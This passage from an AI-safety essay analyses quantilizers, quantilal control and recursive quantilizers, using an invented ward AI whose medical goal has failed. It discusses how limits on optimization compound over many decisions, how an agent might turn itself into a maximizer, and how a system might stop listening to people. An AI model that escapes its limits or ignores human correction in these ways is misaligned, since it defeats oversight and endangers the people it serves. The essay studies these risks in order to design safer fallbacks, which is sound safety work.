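Suppose a patient can survive one heavy bleeding but not five on successive days. A physician who drew each day's treatment independently from γ would bleed a patient to death in five days once in 100,000 cases. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 bleeds heavily 20 per cent of the time, so it would do this about once in 3,000 cases. With q = 0.1, it bleeds heavily 90 per cent of the time and would kill 59 per cent of its patients in five days.

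On each day, the AI keeps the probability of heavy bleeding to at most 1/q times its usual value. But these factors multiply across steps, so a particular sequence of T actions can become (1/q)^T times as likely. For q = 0.5 and T = 20, that is 1,048,576 times. If the hidden cost depends on the whole sequence and averages K under γ, the bound on its expected value is K/q^T. Twenty decisions at q = 0.5 therefore allow as much selection as one decision with a q of about one in a million.

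To limit the factor for the whole sequence to 10, each of the T decisions needs a quantile of 0.1^(1/T). The table shows the results for the original ward scores, where imitation averages 4.04.

| Number of decisions | Quantile for each decision | Average U per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 5.23 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 4.29 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 4.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 4.04 |

A ward with 20 patients reaches a hundred decisions in five days. If harm can build up over the whole sequence, an AI that stays within this limit will do little more than imitate the physician by the end of the week.

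### Ranking whole plans

The AI could instead quantilize once over complete plans, such as twenty-day courses of treatment, ranked by total score. However many days a course lasts, it would then be at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, which means at most twice as likely when q = 0.5.

This also makes better use of a given limit. If each day's treatment is an independent draw from γ, the best tenth of twenty-day courses averages about 4.9 points a day, compared with 4.29 for deciding each day separately under the same total factor of 10. The advantage shrinks as courses get longer, because good and bad days average out in nearly every course. With a thousand decisions, the best tenth averages only about 4.16.

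The designer needs a trusted distribution over plans. The ward book can supply one if it records what the physician did for each patient from admission to discharge. Otherwise, the designer has to build plans by predicting the physician's actions one day at a time, and then prediction errors also multiply. If an imitator makes a harmful treatment 5 per cent more likely each day than the physician does, it makes a twenty-day run of that treatment 2.7 times as likely, and a hundred-day run 131 times as likely. The pessimistic imitator avoids this because it never gives an action more probability than the physician does.

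A useful plan must also be a rule for what to do in every condition the patient might develop, because a course of treatment fixed on Monday would not account for a fever that starts on Wednesday. But a ward book records only what the physician did in the conditions that came up.

The limit on plans applies to good results too. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable under the status quo, a quantilizer would probably not achieve them. Suppose ordinary practice keeps a ward free of childbed fever for a whole year once in a thousand years. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranked year-long plans would do so in at most one year in a hundred.

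### When the costs are independent

If the hidden cost of each decision doesn't depend on earlier decisions, the costs don't compound. Each decision then has an expected cost of at most k/q, and T decisions have a total expected cost of at most Tk/q. With the corrected k of 2.57, twenty decisions at q = 0.5 have an expected cost of at most 102.8. That is twice the physician's 51.4, whereas with compounding it could be about a million times as much.

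The assumption is fairly reasonable for treatments given to different patients, but not for successive treatments of the same patient, since a fifth bleeding is far more dangerous than a first. A designer could therefore have the quantilizer choose a separate plan for each patient's whole stay. At q = 0.5, the expected harm to each patient would be at most twice the expected harm from the physician's whole course of treatment.

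This limit could still fail to cover harm that one patient's treatment does to another. If the AI shortens each round a little, every patient's treatment looks normal, but the AI may carry infection between beds more often than any physician did. Similarly, slightly generous doses from a shared stock of opium could leave none for the last patient.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to cases where an action changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. She uses a finite Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states and actions in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, nonnegative penalty, which takes the place of the hidden cost. The agent knows only that the penalty averages at most k under a trusted policy, such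 as the physician's.

The important ratio here is between shares of time. If the physician's patients spend 4 per cent of their days in a weakened state and the AI's patients spend 12 per cent, the ratio for that state is 3. Adding up the penalties state by state, as in the proof of the k/q bound, shows that the AI's average penalty is at most k times its largest ratio for any state. Its guaranteed value is

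average reward − k × (largest ratio).

Kosoy calls a policy "quantilal" if it maximizes this value. Both averages can discount later days, that is, give them less weight.

In an invented example, a patient is "rested" after a day without bleeding, "bled once" after one day of bleeding, and "weak" after two or more days of bleeding in a row. The old humoral score gives these states 2, 6 and 8 points. The physician bleeds each patient on one day in five, whatever their state, and k is 0.5.

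| Policy | Rested | Bled once | Weak | Average score | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 80% | 16% | 4% | 2.88 | 1 | 2.38 |
| Quantilizing every day, q = 0.36 | 44% | 25% | 31% | 4.84 | 7.7 | 0.98 |
| Quantilal policy | 44% | 44% | 11% | 4.44 | 2.8 | 3.06 |

The daily quantilizer never makes bleeding more than 2.8 times as likely as the physician does. But it takes two bleedings to make a patient weak, so the ratio for that state is squared, to about 7.7. The quantilal policy makes no state more than 2.8 times as likely as the physician does. One such policy always bleeds a rested patient, bleeds them again the next day a quarter of the time, and always lets a weak patient rest.

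Kosoy proved that a quantilal policy needs to know only the present state and the time, or only the state under a standard form of discounting. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. Its guaranteed value is at least as good as the physician's. If the physician's policy doesn't change with time, that value also approaches a finite limit as the discount rate approaches zero. Of the guarantees discussed here for an agent that goes beyond imitation, this is the most useful for a fallback with no end date, because it doesn't collapse as the number of decisions grows.

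An agent can also compute the policy fairly efficiently. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* gives a method whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the model. The method solves an optimization problem whose unknowns are the shares of time spent taking each action in each state. These shares must be consistent with how patients move between states, and they must exclude any state the physician's patients never reach. The solution is the set of shares with the best worst case, which determines how often to take each action in each state.

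All of this assumes that the agent knows the model. Kosoy left for future work the cases where the agent must learn the process or cannot fully see the state. On the night of the discovery, the ward AI's model of disease is only a few hours old. The states must also capture everything the penalty depends on. If a fifth bleeding is worse than a second, "weak" is too coarse a state, and the AI needs a separate state for each number of bleedings. If the states record the patient's entire history, the AI must again rank whole plans and needs a trusted distribution over them.

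If the reward is the same in every state, the best ratio is 1, and the AI's patients spend the same share of time in each state as the physician's patients do. The AI imitates the physician's results but may take different actions to reach them.

### Would a quantilizer replace itself?

An agent that runs for a long time has many chances to change its own program or build another agent to help it. The danger is clearest for a satisficer, which only needs its expected score to reach a set minimum. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer can easily reach that minimum by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer for the same goal can always expect at least as high a score, and becoming one may be much simpler than working out a complicated plan.

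A commenter gave the example of a satisficer on a game show who will settle for an expected prize of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. She knows she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she made herself a maximizer first, she would hold out for the 10 and her expected prize would be exactly 9, so she can reach her target only if she stops being a satisficer.

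Another commenter objected that this only happens because the target is outside the utility function, and that an agent that got nothing for extra paperclips would have no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a capped utility function. Arbital explains that a cap gives little protection, because an agent that wants to paint one car pink can still go to extreme lengths to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

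If the goal were to hit an exact value, a maximizer would be less attractive because it would overshoot. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* studies algorithms that make the expected value of some variable equal to a given target. To use one on the ward, somebody would first have to choose a variable that still means something, such as the number of deaths or the amount of opium.

According to Arbital, quantilizers do better than satisficers here because a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer". The reasoning is that quantilizing is the best response to an adversary who can make unlikely outcomes very bad. An agent that judged possible successors by their guaranteed value would reject a maximizer, whose guaranteed value on the ward is very low.

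But the quantilizer's program ranks actions by U, not by their guaranteed values, and building a maximizer would rank very high. The only protection is that this action is rare under γ. This may be why *Embedded Agency* expresses doubt that quantilizers would preserve themselves. It adds that existing proofs about when an agent can trust its future self cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers that aim for a threshold.

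Rarity under γ also gives less protection as decisions accumulate. Suppose a physician would hand the ward over to a maximizing program in one decision out of a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might do so in one out of 100,000. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one handover is about 1 per cent for the physician and nearly 10 per cent for the quantilizer. Even one handover could be permanent.

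Smaller steps are harder to exclude. Arbital notes that an agent can add optimization at many points without building a new agent, for example by taking the highest-ranked option at a step where a random good one would be enough. Physicians often write standing orders and train assistants, so these actions are common under γ. An AI could write a standing order to always give the treatment with the highest score, and the assistants would then maximize on its behalf.

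If γ describes only bedside treatments, it contains no entry for editing a program, so the AI cannot choose to do it. If the suspension lasts for years, somebody will have to repair the AI or move it to a new machine, and it is safer for a person to do this than for the builders to add such actions to γ. A flat U is also safer than a leftover score, because under a flat U building a maximizer ranks no higher than serving broth.

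### Could repeated quantilizing repair the goal?

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proposed a way for an AI to learn the trusted distribution. The AI would search for a distribution that fits people's feedback, and it would quantilize the search because a free search could exploit flaws in that feedback. Quantilizing the search requires a trusted distribution over distributions, which the AI would learn in the same way, and so on without end. To keep this manageable, the AI would learn a single distribution for all the levels, representing something like the human idea of a way of doing things that isn't suspicious. It would start by optimizing very little and mostly asking questions.

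Demski revised the proposal in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. People provide a starting distribution over question-answering systems and a starting rule for scoring them. The AI quantilizes to get a better distribution over these systems. It then draws two systems independently, asks one for a new scoring rule and the other for a new safe distribution, and quantilizes again using both. It repeats this process until another round changes nothing.

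This could in principle repair a goal as well as limit how hard it is pursued, because the score can change each round. The first round would score systems by taking people's feedback literally, so on the ward it would favour systems that praise balanced humours. Later rounds could use a more intelligent interpretation of the same feedback, on which the builders had wanted healthy patients. The literal feedback would still influence the result, because every later round starts from systems that passed the first.

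Demski gives several reasons to doubt that it would work. Each round can multiply the probability of a catastrophe by 1/q. If the starting distribution has a one-in-a-million risk and q is 0.5, the simple bound on the risk exceeds 1 after twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The risk could stay small if each round made the next one much safer. For example, if every new distribution had half the risk of the one before, the total over all rounds would be at most four in a million. Demski sees no clear argument that safety would improve enough from round to round.

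Random choice is also dangerous when the chosen system will choose the next one. A system that mistakes paleness for health would pick successors that make the same mistake, and nothing in the procedure necessarily corrects it. Systems with coherent but wrong values may also greatly outnumber those that fit the feedback well. If one starting system in a hundred would be catastrophic and the AI needs q = 0.001 to find one that works, the bound on the risk is 0.01/0.001 = 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

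In comments on the post, Demski suggested sampling only systems close to the current one, and stopping when the next round cannot improve on every earlier one. But two systems can give nearly identical answers and still differ on the one that matters, such as which scoring rule to use next.

The most relevant worry for the ward is that a partly trained system could stop listening to people on important matters because it is sure they are mistaken. The AI does know better than its builders about humours, but the same confidence would be dangerous if it extended to what patients ought to want. Demski had come to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for this project. Even if the project worked, the AI would need something else to do at the bedside until the procedure finished.

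### Stopping, imitating or asking

For the ward, the simplest alternative is to stop. Stopping carries no risk from a faulty γ, and no risk compounds over time. It also makes the problem obvious, whereas an AI that carries on fairly well might run for a year before anybody notices that its goal has failed. The drawback is that a stopped AI gets nothing done. One commenter on *Recursive Quantilizers II* made this point about an AI that interprets all feedback as an order to shut down, calling it safe but not "performant".

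But patients depend on the AI, so its inaction does more harm as time passes. Suppose that leaving a patient without care does 1 unit of harm on the first day and twice as much on each later day, until the total reaches 100, when the patient dies. The table compares this harm with the total expected hidden cost of the other options, using the corrected costs and assuming that costs on different days are independent. In the last column, the pessimistic imitator is assumed to ask the physician in 28 per cent of cases, as it did when its models of him first disagreed.

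| Days suspended | Stop | Imitate | Quantilize, q = 0.5 | Imitate and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 31 | 12.9 | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 25.7 | 51.4 | 19.7 |

Stopping is the best choice for one day, but from the fourth day on it is worse than imitation. If a nurse can take over within the hour, the AI should probably stop. A ward with no nurse needs another rule by the end of the week. The AI can also stop partially, by removing bleeding and purging from γ while still bringing food and water.

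Plain imitation has the advantage that its factor stays at 1 over any number of decisions. Its harm still adds up, because the AI repeats the physician's mistakes every day. An AI that copies a fixed record of the physician would also miss what he would learn from his patients over a year, and this matters more the longer the suspension lasts.

After the first day or two in the table, the quantilizer does more harm than any other option except stopping, so its gains must justify that harm. They could for the patient in pain, but not if the quantilizer is using a leftover humoral score. A longer suspension strengthens the case for ranking each patient's whole stay instead of each day's treatment, but only if somebody has a good record of whole stays.

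Asking does less harm than imitating throughout the table because the imitator itself acts only in ways its models agree the physician might, and here they agree on little bleeding. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also showed that such an imitator needs help less and less often as it learns, provided one of its models is correct. Rarer questions save the physician's time and also make the AI safer. Counting both the AI's own choices and the physician's answers, a treatment can be up to 1.28 times as likely as if he had made every decision. Over twenty decisions, a particular sequence could become about 139 times as likely if the AI kept asking at the same rate, but the factor falls as the questions become rarer.

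The physician must be there to answer, though, and he may not answer well. If the AI asks him which treatment to give, he may say to bleed the patient, since he still believes in humours. The AI could then treat the patient tonight, but it would learn nothing about what its goal should have been. It could instead ask whether he would rather see the patient recover or see the patient's humours in balance. His answer could settle many later decisions, whereas the AI would have to keep asking about treatments for as long as the goal is suspended.

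An AI can also use different rules for different cases. A commenter on *Recursive Quantilizers II* suggested an agent that follows a safe baseline policy except in situations on an approved list, which people lengthen over time. On the ward, the physicians might first agree on what counts as success for a broken leg. The AI could then go back to pursuing a goal for those patients, while it keeps imitating for the fevers, where the physicians still disagree.
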